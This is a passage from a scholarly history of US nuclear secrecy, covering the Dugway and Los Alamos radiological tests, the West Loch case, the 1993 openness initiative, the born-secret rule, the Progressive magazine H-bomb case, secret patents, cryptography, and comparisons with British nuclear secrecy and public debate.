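Between 1949 and 1952 the Army Chemical Corps carried out 65 tests of radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. It released about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum onto the ground. In May 1948 an expert panel recommended classifying the whole program as Secret, Restricted Data. In August the panel instead recommended making the program's existence public, after the AEC's biomedical advisers argued that the subject already appeared, in distorted form, in nearly every Sunday supplement.

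Officials still kept the field tests secret. A briefing memorandum for Truman described the risk as negligible but warned of "an adverse public reaction" because, it said, people did not truly understand radiation. Joseph Hamilton, who chaired the panel on the tests' safety, worried that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters would find the site. He and the Chemical Corps both proposed announcing the tests, but defense officials refused. The program stayed formally secret until 1974, and few people knew of it before 1993. Apart from the classification stamps, the inquiry found no document arguing that knowledge of the program's general outline would endanger national security.

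In 1949 a committee led by James Conant, who also advised the AEC on the hydrogen bomb, considered what to tell the public about atomic and radiological weapons. Some members opposed releasing more information about atomic weapons, and one reason they gave was that the public had not asked for it. People could hardly ask for details of programs they had not heard of, but the members may have been right that most Americans wanted secrets kept.

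At Los Alamos the military reason was much stronger. Between 1944 and 1961 the laboratory exploded bomb components containing radioactive lanthanum in 244 tests to check whether an implosion was symmetrical. For most of that time no other method could do this. Los Alamos ran the tests only when the wind blew away from the town and laboratory, which often meant toward Pueblo and Spanish-speaking communities. Exposures there were lower than in Los Alamos, and the laboratory surveyed the roads for contamination. But it made no concerted effort to tell the Pueblo people about the program until 1994, although some of them had worked at the laboratory as laborers and domestic staff.

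The inquiry concluded that the physical harm from all the radiation it studied was probably smaller than the damage from the secrecy and later failures to be honest about it (quoted in AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments*, 1995). This is hard to test because cancers caused by such doses look like any others. But the loss of trust had practical effects. When federally funded scientists began to study thyroid disease around Hanford, some residents would probably not have believed a reassuring result, even a correct one.

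### The study the Navy did not have to publish

Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to write a detailed statement, and make it available to the public, before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The law gives people a chance to object before the agency acts, which residents near Hanford did not have in 1949. The Supreme Court decided how far this duty extends to nuclear weapons in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981).

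The Navy had built storage bunkers at West Loch, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, that could hold nuclear weapons. It would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to put any there. Its published assessment found that the construction would have no significant environmental effect, and did not discuss a nuclear accident. Local groups sued, pointing out that three air facilities were nearby and that a crash might cause such an accident. An appeals court told the Navy to write a hypothetical environmental impact statement describing the effects of storing nuclear weapons at West Loch without revealing whether the Navy intended to store them there.

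All nine justices agreed to reverse this decision. Justice William Rehnquist's opinion for the Court proceeded roughly as follows:

1. The Act has two aims, to make agencies consider the environment and to inform the public.
2. Congress made the second aim subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified information.
3. Whether the Navy stored nuclear weapons at West Loch was classified, so it did not have to publish a statement that would reveal this. The appeals court had invented the hypothetical statement, which no law required.
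4. The first aim still applied. If the Navy actually proposed to store nuclear weapons there, it had to prepare a statement for its own use.

No outsider could enforce the fourth point, because a court would first have to establish that the Navy had made such a proposal, and whether it had was secret. The Court accepted this and called the Navy's compliance "beyond judicial scrutiny in this case".

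The Navy had a legitimate interest in keeping attackers and thieves from learning where it stored its nuclear weapons. But the appeals court's solution might have protected that interest if the Navy had written the same kind of statement for every site that could hold them. Congress could have required this but did not. Residents therefore had a right to a public explanation of most hazards near their homes, but not of the hazard from nuclear weapons.

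In 1995, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments saw the same weakness in the law on secret releases of radiation. It called for some substitute for public scrutiny when agencies classify their environmental statements, and thought something like the Green Run could still happen. The General Accounting Office (1996), which audits the government for Congress, took up that warning in testimony to the Senate.

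### The openness initiative

On December 7, 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that her department would start releasing much of what it had kept secret. She disclosed 204 unannounced nuclear tests carried out between 1963 and 1990, nearly a fifth of all American tests. She also revealed that the country had produced 89 metric tons of weapon-grade plutonium, and spoke publicly about the plutonium injections. The Department of Energy later wrote that this openness had required profound change in an agency that began in the Manhattan Project.

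Secrecy about the tests had been only partly effective. Seismologists outside the government had already detected many of the 204 explosions, and Soviet instruments could presumably do at least as well. Small tests were harder to detect, so the secrecy may have hidden something from the Soviet military. But it also left Congress and the public to argue about limits on testing for three decades without an official count of the tests.

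The department set up a telephone line for people who thought they had been experimented on. It assigned three people to answer a few dozen calls a day, but by early January the line was receiving 6,000 to 10,000 a day. The inquiry transferred more than a million pages to the National Archives, according to the Clinton administration's *Building Public Trust*.

Under an executive order that Clinton signed in April 1995, agencies declassified old files in bulk, and reviewers later found Restricted Data in some boxes that were already open. In 1998 Congress ordered new checks, which slowed the release of unrelated records. SEAB's *Responsible Openness*, a 1997 report from a panel advising the Secretary of Energy, had called for more openness because decades of secrecy had made the public and its representatives suspicious of the Department of Energy.

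### Which rules kept these things secret

Much of this secrecy concerned weapons, and some of it did not depend on the born-secret rule.

| Case | Authority for secrecy | Weapon-related or military reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | Wartime classification rules that the AEC inherited, applied through its declassification review | Weak. Friedell thought the guide allowed release |
| Green Run | Apparently both systems: Restricted Data for plutonium production, military classification for intelligence methods | Strong for the purpose, weaker for the hazard |
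| Castle Bravo | Restricted Data | Strong for the bomb's design, weak for the contaminated area |
| Radiological weapons tests | Restricted Data at first, later mainly military classification | Possible for the details, but unrecorded for the program's existence |
| Lanthanum tests | Bomb design, which is Restricted Data | Strong for the method, weak for the hazard |
| West Loch | Executive-order classification, on which the Court relied, although deployments are also Formerly Restricted Data | Real, since the location could help an attacker |
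| Unannounced tests | Weapon development, which is Restricted Data | Some for small tests, little for those that outsiders had detected |

The plutonium case is the hardest to blame on the statute, because a report about what patients excreted is only distantly related to making a bomb. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the classification rules of the time allowed officials to protect the government's "prestige" as well as its security. An ordinary military agency could have used those rules in the same way. But the AEC had inherited a system in which everything was secret until someone released it, so its staff could keep the report secret by refusing to approve its release, without having to show that it was dangerous.

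In 1951 President Truman limited classification under his executive orders to matters of national security. The limit did not apply to information that a statute already protected, including Restricted Data. It also did not stop officials from withholding other information to avoid bad publicity, which they reportedly still cited in the early 1970s as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections. Patients and residents could not challenge such reasons while the reasons and the events were secret.

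## Private research and the Progressive magazine case, 1947–1980

Most of the secrets in the earlier disputes came from the government's own laboratories and plants. The government interprets the Atomic Energy Act as also covering privately generated data, meaning information within the definition of Restricted Data that a person produced without access to government secrets. The AEC held this view from its first year but never asked a court to rule on it.

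The fullest account of the AEC's reasons is a study by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, which the House Committee on Government Operations printed in its 1980 report. Hewlett worked from the AEC's internal papers and minutes, and as a government historian he had little reason to exaggerate the doubts of the AEC's lawyers. His evidence mostly shows that the AEC relied on the born-secret rule internally but hesitated to state it in a regulation, although he begins by stating that the agency "consistently relied" on the rule, even for ideas in the mind of a private citizen working at home.

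### Contracts and centrifuges

In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark told the AEC that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic development, "whether under government sponsorship or otherwise". He conceded that applying the law to private work raised difficulties, and suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words, such as "whatever the source or origin". The AEC forwarded his letter to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but nobody took the suggestion further.

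For the next 13 years the question hardly mattered. Companies needed the AEC's data to work on reactors, and to get it they signed contracts or access agreements that bound them to its secrecy rules. The AEC could therefore control what they discovered without claiming power over outsiders.

In 1960 several American companies asked to develop the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. If centrifuges made uranium-235 cheaply in small plants, a country might be able to produce bomb material in secret. But private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, so excluding American companies would have put them at a disadvantage.

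The AEC's staff first proposed the usual exchange, in which a company would get access to secret data and give the AEC its results. They noticed that the rule would not cover a company that did not want the AEC's data, so in November they extended it to such companies. When some companies objected, the AEC added a phrase confirming that the rule applied "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". The rule took effect in April 1961 and implied that a company's own research on centrifuges would be secret from the start.

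### "Private Restricted Data"

By 1963 the staff had found companies that seemed to fall outside even this rule. Some were developing commercial devices that had no nuclear purpose but could help someone make bomb material. The easiest solution was to declassify such work, but the staff feared this would help more countries get nuclear weapons. In July 1964 they proposed a new regulation, Part 26, which for the first time stated openly that Restricted Data included the work of people who had never worked in any government atomic program. Anyone who wanted to pass on such information, which a later draft called "Private Restricted Data", would need a permit from the AEC.

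The AEC staff had considered forbidding private people to share centrifuge data but rejected the idea because it would present "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking people's property without due process or compensation. Before publishing the draft, the AEC showed it to the Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented utilities and equipment makers. The Forum raised no constitutional objections, but it worried that the AEC would let trade secrets reach competitors. The AEC revised the draft to meet its criticisms.

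The first serious challenge came from inside the government. In 1965 the AEC consulted the Justice Department about its authority over private work, and Wayne Barrett, a lawyer in the department's Office of Legal Counsel, was not convinced that it had any. He accepted that the definition of Restricted Data, read alone, could include private work. But he thought controlling such work was so drastic a step that Congress would have said so if it had intended it. He reviewed the sections the AEC relied on, and Franklin Parks, the AEC's expert on the subject, replied.

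| Section of the 1954 Act | Barrett's reading | Parks's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 141: the AEC's policy is to control the dissemination of Restricted Data | A statement of policy, which grants no power | Its meaning depends on the rest of the chapter |
| 145(a): contractors and licensees must agree to keep out people without clearance | Without a contract or license, the AEC has no control | This is only one way of carrying out the policy |
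| 145(b): the AEC shall not permit uncleared people to have access | The AEC must not disclose the data itself | This is another way of carrying out the policy |
| 161(i): the AEC may make rules to protect data received in authorized activities | Its power extends only to people with whom it has a contractual relationship | The AEC was relying on its general power to make regulations, in section 161(p) |
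| 224–227: criminal penalties | Congress aimed them at treason and conspiracy | No disagreement |

Parks admitted that Barrett's arguments had "substantial merit". He mainly answered that Congress in 1946 had wanted above all to protect the secret of the bomb, and that lawyers should read the whole chapter in that light. Hewlett concluded that Parks had made the AEC's position look better by putting it in historical context, but had not strictly refuted Barrett.

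In 1966 the Justice Department agreed to the regulation on condition that the AEC delete specific references to criminal penalties. The AEC replaced them with references to court injunctions. The compromise was odd because American courts are usually more willing to let the government punish a publication than forbid it in advance.

The AEC published the draft for comment in 1967. The atomic energy committee of the New York City Bar Association replied that the statute, the hearings and the congressional reports did not address data from people with no connection to the government. It called the broad wording of the definition "fragile support" for such a limit on private rights. The committee also thought that, even if Congress had granted the power, the regulation would violate the First Amendment because the government had not shown a clear and present danger or drawn its restrictions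 narrowly. Harold Green, a former AEC lawyer who had also studied the Joint Committee, thought the AEC had authority under the statute but doubted that the regulation was constitutional or practical.

The AEC's lawyers then tried to define the secret categories more precisely. Other staff members complained that precise definitions left loopholes, but if the definitions stayed broad, private researchers could not tell what the regulation forbade. In January 1969 the commissioners, still unconvinced, asked for more outside legal advice. They never issued Part 26.

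Later that year KMS Industries, a Michigan company, told the AEC that it was trying to start fusion reactions with lasers, research that might also be relevant to weapons. The AEC returned to its 1950s method of negotiating contracts under which it paid nothing and the other party accepted its secrecy rules, which worked only with those willing to sign.

### What Congress had meant

The government argued that the law covered private work because it applied to "all data". Congress had made no exception for private work, and nothing in the record suggested that it had wanted one. Wellerstein, the historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks the drafters did not foresee this reading. The circumstances of 1946 support him, because the same Act gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material and so left little private research to consider. The New York City Bar Association dated the first important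 private work to after 1954.

There is some evidence on the other side, since the senators of 1946 had at least heard that the Espionage Act did not cover private discoveries, though they left no explanation connecting their definition to that gap. When Congress rewrote the law in 1954, seven years after the Joint Committee had received the Attorney General's letter, it still did not add the words he had suggested. It may have considered them unnecessary or not wanted to decide the question. The text favors the government, but Barrett argues persuasively that legislators who meant to control what private citizens worked out for themselves would probably have mentioned it.

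### Morland's article

The government finally had to defend its reading in court because of *The Progressive*, a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and managing editor, Sam Day, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article on government secrecy about nuclear weapons. Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. DeVolpi, Marsh and two colleagues (1981) report in *Born Secret* that he spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing officials and others. All four worked at Argonne National Laboratory, a government laboratory that does not design weapons. Morland had consulted two of them, and all four reviewed a draft, so they took part in the case they describe.

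The article claimed to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Day believed that the mystique around the bomb mainly discouraged the public from discussing the weapons, which left people with an interest in the arms race free to continue it. He thought the mystique did not stop any government with the industry and the desire to build the bomb.

A graduate student who had received a draft gave it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the magazine not to print it and, when the editors refused, passed the draft to the Department of Energy. The editors also sent the department a copy and asked it to check the facts. The department replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and the magazine could publish if it cut or rewrote them. The editors decided to print the whole article.

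On March 9, 1979, a federal court temporarily forbade publication, and on March 26 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last until a full trial. The government argued that it could classify even public information if an author combined it in a way that would cause grave harm, and that anything Morland had worked out himself would still be Restricted Data. It did not argue that he had seen secret documents or that anyone had stolen them.

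Part of the hearing was closed, and Morland and the editors could not attend it. They had refused security clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could write. Their lawyers obtained clearances but could not tell them what the government's witnesses had said, so the defendants could not directly answer the secret evidence against their article.

### The Pentagon Papers test

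The most important precedent was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Court's brief joint opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. The justices then explained their votes separately, and three of their opinions mattered most in 1979:

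- Potter Stewart would have required that publication surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".
- William Brennan thought that conjecture about harm could never be enough. Even if a disclosure might set off a nuclear war, the government would have to prove that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause it.
- Byron White thought the government had failed at least in the absence of "express and appropriately limited congressional authorization".

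The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act supplied the authorization White had found missing, since it lets courts forbid violations in advance. The magazine answered that the authorization was neither express nor limited. The Act forbids people to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data but does not mention publishing, and its definition of Restricted Data covers almost everything about atomic energy.

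Warren sided with the government. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by sparing it some "blind alleys", though it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. He found concepts in it that he had not found in public sources, and Morland's skill in selecting and combining information also concerned him. He compared publication to revealing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had mentioned in 1931 as something a government could prevent. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to deaths on an enormous scale.

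Warren also found "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details about the bomb's construction to debate nuclear policy, and this was his best point. The arguments over the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had depended on its power, its cost and its likely victims, and a citizen could weigh all of these without knowing how the bomb worked. Morland would answer that nobody could judge the secrecy system without testing whether it protected anything, but a newspaper could report that an amateur had found the secret without printing the secret itself.

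His finding of direct and immediate harm is much less convincing. He said only that the article "could possibly" help some country, which would then have to decide to build the weapon and spend years and vast sums on it. That falls well short of what Stewart and Brennan had asked for in 1971. He was probably applying a looser test because the possible harm was so great, which many people would find reasonable.

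Warren did not expressly rule on the born-secret rule. He held that the statute was not vague or overbroad and that it covered magazines, but he justified the injunction by the harm this article might do. The House Committee on Government Operations considered that he had arguably accepted the rule tacitly. But a judge could follow his reasoning without accepting that a private calculation is secret as soon as its author writes it down.

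### Overbreadth and the spread of weapons

A law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with speech the government may forbid. The magazine argued that Congress had chosen the most drastic means available by covering all data on whole subjects, regardless of where the data came from or how many people already knew them, unless an official had declassified them. It added that ordinary citizens had no fair way to know what officials had declassified. Mary Cheh, a law professor at George Washington University, also criticized the Act as overbroad. In a January 1980 article, she called its controls on information "sweeping yet ambiguous" and argued that Congress had to confront the uncertainty it had created.

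The government could reply that the Act's penalties for private people are narrower than its definition, since they apply only to someone who intends harm or has "reason to believe" it will result. But a publisher would have to guess how a prosecutor might interpret that phrase, and might leave out lawful material to be safe.

*The Progressive* relied on a 1945 appeals court decision that overturned the espionage conviction of a man named Heine. He had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany from magazines, catalogs, correspondence and conversations. The court overturned the conviction because the information was lawfully open to anyone willing to collect it. The government answered that most of the Restricted Data in Morland's article was not publicly available in that form.

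The government's best argument was about proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. In June 1980 the Energy Department told the House committee that the born-secret rule was as vital in an age of proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the Second World War. The case for secrecy was in one way stronger than in 1946, when senators expected Soviet scientists to discover the secrets themselves before long. A less advanced country might take much longer and gain more from a hint.

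DeVolpi and colleagues thought the hint was worth little in this case. The draft they saw contained serious errors and no quantitative information. In their view, only a large country with advanced technology could have used it, in a program costing billions of dollars, and any well-qualified research group would come up with the same ideas. But before the government took any public action, one of the four, George Stanford, warned Day that publication might remove some of the bomb's mystique and start research that would not otherwise have begun. Nobody could measure that risk, and a requirement to prove "immediate" harm would not cover it.

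The lawsuit itself made the secret less secure. Officials normally refuse to confirm or deny published accounts of weapons because, as Norris Bradbury recognized in 1946, objecting to a passage would show that it was right. To win the injunction, the government released a sworn statement by Secretary of Defense Harold Brown that Morland's account was generally correct. Several government scientists called this a serious breach of security. Without that confirmation, a foreign government would have had little reason to trust an amateur's article over the many other speculations in print.

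### Why no appeals court ruled

*The Progressive* appealed and asked for a fast hearing. The appeals court refused. In July 1979 the Supreme Court also declined to order one because the magazine had been slow to file its papers, though two justices dissented. The appeals court heard the arguments on September 13.

By then Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, had written a long letter that disclosed much the same information. He believed the government let prominent scientists publish such material but punished outsiders. On August 27 he sent the letter to three members of Congress and several newspapers. On September 15 the government obtained an order barring *The Daily Californian*, a student-oriented paper in Berkeley, from printing it. The next day a Wisconsin newspaper, *The Madison Press Connection*, printed it. On September 17 the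 government dropped both cases, and *The Progressive* was soon able to publish the article.

The appeals judges never ruled, because American courts decide only live disputes and this one had ended. Warren's order was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which does not bind other courts. The few earlier reported cases under the same criminal provision had concerned espionage, so they did not show whether the provision could apply to a journalist.

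The Justice Department considered a prosecution, which could have produced a ruling, for about a year. In the settlement of September 4, 1980, it agreed not to prosecute anyone. Warren released about 95 percent of the secret court papers. Most of the rest became "sensitive data", which people could read but not quote verbatim for five years. Warren refused to remove his orders from the record or to award costs to the defendants, who had spent about $250,000.

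The uncertainty was useful to the government. At a House hearing in March 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey, a California Republican and former prosecutor, asked whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's deputy general counsel, answered, "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases." He denied that this was a deliberate policy. But the government had an incentive to rely on the threat, because a court might have limited the rule if a case went to trial, while fear of prosecution might keep a writer silent without a trial.

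### Classified criticism

The government also classified some criticism of its secrecy during the dispute. On April 25, 1979, DeVolpi and colleagues wrote to Senator John Glenn to ask Congress to investigate the government's release of classified information in the case. They warned that officials who could selectively classify and declassify information to influence a policy debate could deprive Americans of information they needed. The Department of Energy classified the letter and kept it classified until March 19, 1980, the day before the House hearing on the subject, even though national publications had already printed it in full.

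The department also classified Hansen's letter and a memorandum by Hugh DeWitt and Ray Kidder, two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory. They had sent the memorandum to the regents of the University of California, which ran the laboratory. In 1978 the department had classified a paper by Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student who had found a weapons document in a public library at Los Alamos. Some of these texts contained technical material, so the department may have had reasons besides avoiding criticism. But the Glenn letter was a request for congressional oversight, and for almost 11 months classification made it harder for Congress to discuss the request openly.

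The pressure on scientists varied. The Argonne scientists reported no pressure to stop speaking and praised the department and their laboratory for letting them speak. DeWitt's laboratory, however, investigated him over classified information in an affidavit he had written for the case. Its security manager noted that some people thought a later decision to declassify the information had made it harder to prosecute him.

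The case prompted an investigation by the House Committee on Government Operations, which ran into similar obstacles. Energy Department witnesses refused to answer questions because the litigation and the criminal inquiry were still open. The Justice Department declined to brief the committee during settlement talks, and the newly released papers had not arrived when the committee finished its report. The committee therefore published the history but withheld its findings and recommendations on the born-secret rule.

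McCloskey proposed two changes to the law. One would have removed lawfully published data, and anything derived from it, from the definition of Restricted Data. The other would have let the government punish private citizens only if they acted with specific intent to harm the United States or help another country. Congress adopted neither, and both the broad definition and the "reason to believe" offense are still in the Act.

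### Secret patents

The House report compared atomic information with two other kinds of private work, starting with inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows certain applications to defense agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who deliberately disobeys can go to prison for up to two years.

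This system is narrower than the born-secret rule, because it takes effect only after an inventor has applied for a patent and an official has issued an order. Even so, the military's patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders in 40 years, though many covered inventions by the government or its contractors. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945 and had denied ten.

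| Date | Secrecy orders in force |
|---|---|
| Mid-1951 | 3,435 |
| End of 1958 | 6,149 |
| Start of 1971 | 5,006 |
| Start of 1978 | 4,109 |
| 1980 | About 3,500 |

Congress meant most secrecy orders on patent applications to lapse after a year unless an agency renewed them. But orders could last through a national emergency, and the one Truman declared in December 1950 had this effect until March 1979. For 27 years, agencies could therefore leave old orders in place without reviewing them. The Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles in 1970, for example, but the secrecy order on their patent application lasted until 1975.

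The end of the emergency was a rare test of what a time limit does. Before orders again needed yearly renewal, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, reviewed its orders and canceled 62 in one year. It had seven left in 1980. The total for all agencies was already falling, so the deadline cannot explain the whole decline. But the NSA's review suggests that some secrets had lasted because nobody had to justify them. The time limit that Congress dropped from the atomic energy bill in 1954 would have prevented this for atomic information.

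The Energy Department used both systems. In 1980 it had 76 secrecy orders on privately owned patent applications, and officials could recall only one order in the previous 14 years that did not involve Restricted Data. Private inventors therefore mostly encountered the born-secret rule through the patent system, which gave them notice and a possible claim to compensation, neither of which Morland had.

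### Codes without a born-secret rule

The second comparison was with cryptography, the study of codes. By the 1970s banks and computer networks had come to need secure communications, so university researchers began publishing on a subject that governments had long kept to themselves. The NSA reasonably feared that foreign governments might learn that their codes were weak and replace them, or might find published methods similar to those that protected American messages.

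The National Security Agency (NSA) tried to act as though it already had legal control over cryptography research. In 1975 a researcher who also worked with the NSA told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much university research, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. Neither agency's lawyers could find such a law. In April 1977 two NSA officials told the NSF that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. When the NSF replied that it had already checked, one of the officials said they would have to get a law passed.

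The NSF agreed to let the NSA review the technical quality of research proposals. An NSA official then thanked the NSF for also agreeing to consider the proposals' security implications, but John Pasta of the NSF denied having agreed to that. In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA code, that it would not fund parts of his research. The NSA wanted to fund those parts itself. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money because he wondered what would happen if the agency wanted to classify his results and he refused.

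The NSA had some legal tools. In April 1978 it obtained a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a university professor, but it withdrew the order after public protest. Export regulations also restricted technical data on cryptography. In May the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that these regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on private scientists' ideas. It thought the government might be able to require review before publication if it drew the rules precisely and provided safeguards.

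The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, disagreed with this opinion and sought a compromise with universities. A study group began to consider voluntary limits on publication. More than two years after the Justice Department wrote the opinion, the government still had not given it to the group's public members. The House committee said they needed it for an informed debate on whether to accept a form of prior restraint.

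The House Committee on Government Operations found no "shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified, but warned that they might acquire that status through regulations or agreements if Congress did nothing. The NSA had the expertise, a plausible security argument and influence over research money, but it had to persuade researchers or issue orders against particular inventions. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act let the Energy Department tell a court that Morland's article had been secret before any official read it.

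### SILEX

The government used its claim over private atomic research again in June 2001. The Energy Department announced that some information about SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers developed by the Australian company Silex Systems, was Restricted Data. This was the first formal use of the procedure for privately generated data. Laser enrichment raised the same fear as the centrifuge had in 1960, that a small plant making bomb material would be easy to hide.

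Silex Systems had been working with USEC, an American enrichment company, and the United States and Australia had signed an agreement on the technology in 1999. Like most of the AEC's permit holders and contractors, Silex had good commercial reasons to cooperate. No court had to decide whether the rule also binds someone who wants to publish.

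## How far the secrecy law itself kept nuclear policy from debate

Americans argued little about nuclear policy in the first years after the war, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made atomic information secret from birth, is an obvious possible cause. The born-secret rule had this effect only if, without it, the public would have debated the policy more widely or the government would have decided it differently. The realistic alternative to the rule was ordinary classification, not openness. The government produced nearly all the important facts itself, and officials could have classified them under the ordinary system, as the armed forces did with their war plans. Without the rule, an official would have had to decide whether to classify each kind of information, and private research would probably have stayed unrestricted. Secrecy in general may therefore have damaged debate a great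 deal even if this particular rule added little.

Secrecy can limit debate in three ways. It withholds facts from the people debating. It excludes people without clearances while officials are deciding. And it deters citizens who may be free to speak but fear breaking the law. Each can happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Britain's decision of 1947

On January 8, 1947, Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers decided that Britain would build an atomic bomb. Attlee left out Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, the two economic ministers, who had objected to the cost of an earlier proposal. Parliament heard nothing until May 1948, when the defense minister answered a question the government had arranged. He said atomic weapons were among those being developed and declined to say more. The government also hid about £100 million of spending. Winston Churchill,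 who had led the opposition, was surprised to discover it when he returned to office in 1951.

Britain had its own atomic secrecy law, the *Atomic Energy Act 1946*, which took effect two months before the decision. Like the American law, it applied to everyone, and information did not have to be marked secret first, but it restricted much less.

| | American Act of 1946 | British Act of 1946 |
|---|---|---|
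| Information covered | "All data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power with it | Descriptions of existing or proposed atomic plant, its purpose, and how it works |
| When officials had to allow release | No duty to release any particular fact | Whenever the minister was satisfied that the information was not important for defense |
| Information already public | Secret until officially declassified | No offense to repeat it, unless it had become public through a breach of the same rule |
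| Maximum penalty | Death, for disclosure with intent to injure the United States | Five years in prison |

The British section does not mention the number of bombs, their cost, or a decision to build them. Attlee had other ways to keep these secret. The Official Secrets Act of 1911 made it a crime for officials to disclose almost any government information without permission. The government also asked newspaper editors not to write about the weapons program, and they generally complied. Governments were still keeping such secrets in the 1970s, when they spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade to the country's submarine missiles. The government did not tell Parliament about it until January 1980.

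In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, a study of whether democracies can control nuclear weapons, Van Buuren finds similarly far-reaching secrecy in Britain, France and Sweden, where governments hid costs and risks, as well as the decision to pursue a weapon, from voters. She attributes this partly to American diplomatic pressure, so these countries do not show what would have happened without the American system. Britain also had a tradition of confidential cabinet decisions and disciplined parties, which would have kept many legislators out of nuclear policy anyway.

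Even so, Attlee's committee excluded nearly everyone from a nuclear decision, though Britain had no American-style rule. Britain may even have become more secretive than the United States. *UK Nuclear Weapons*, a comment from the British defense institute RUSI, argues that American openness and Congress's persistence make Britain's warhead program look opaque.

Secrecy did not always prevent argument in Europe either. Swedes argued publicly in the late 1950s about whether to build a bomb, and their government eventually gave up the idea. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in Britain in 1958, drew tens of thousands of people to its protests.

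### Three American debates under the rule

Americans also held large public debates on nuclear policy while the born-secret rule was in force, including one about nuclear tests. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests in the 1956 campaign. Much of the argument over the next seven years was about fallout, which anyone with the right instruments could measure. The Joint Committee held public hearings on fallout in 1957. From 1958, scientists in St. Louis collected baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that builds up in bones and teeth.

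The other main question was whether the United States could detect underground Soviet tests. In 1958 the AEC reported that instruments had detected its first contained underground explosion no more than a few hundred miles away. The journalist I. F. Stone learned from government seismologists that a station in Alaska, more than 2,000 miles away, had recorded it, and the AEC corrected its statement. In closed session, senators heard much of the military case against a test ban. In September 1963 they voted 80 to 19 to approve a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

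The debate over missile defense began after the Johnson administration announced in 1967 that it would deploy nuclear-armed interceptors, some near large cities. In March 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat such a system with light decoys, or by blinding its radars with nuclear explosions. Bethe had access to secrets, and the AEC had censored his 1950 article in the same magazine, but he and Garwin could make their case without describing the design of any warhead.

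Scientists testified against the missile defense system in open Senate hearings in 1969. By then the Nixon administration wanted it mainly to protect American missiles in their silos. George Rathjens, who later reported Morland's article to the government, calculated that about a quarter of those missiles would survive a Soviet attack without the system. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter calculated that 5 percent would. They differed partly over how much blast a silo could withstand and how powerful Soviet warheads were. The best figures for both were secret, so readers could follow the dispute but not settle it. In August the system survived a tied vote in the Senate.

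In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands of people rallied in New York in June 1982, and that November voters approved the idea in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not. The campaigners argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal and that both were far larger than deterrence required. They could support this with published counts of missiles and warheads, many of which had become public through arms control negotiations. They did not need to know the exact size of the American stockpile, which was still secret.

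So the rule did not make public debate impossible, even about weapons, but in these debates outsiders could get most of the facts. The stockpile grew from 299 weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960, probably the most important change of the decade, but there was no comparable public debate about how many the country needed. According to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), President Eisenhower also considered using nuclear weapons in 1954 and 1959, and authorized some commanders to launch them if he could not be reached. Voters could not debate that authorization because they did not know about it.

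The absence of debate in these cases is consistent with the criticism that secrecy limited public discussion, but only part of it could be attributed to the Atomic Energy Act. The size of the stockpile was Restricted Data under the Act. Eisenhower, like any president, could have kept most of his deliberations and orders to commanders secret without the Act.

### Other reasons for the silence

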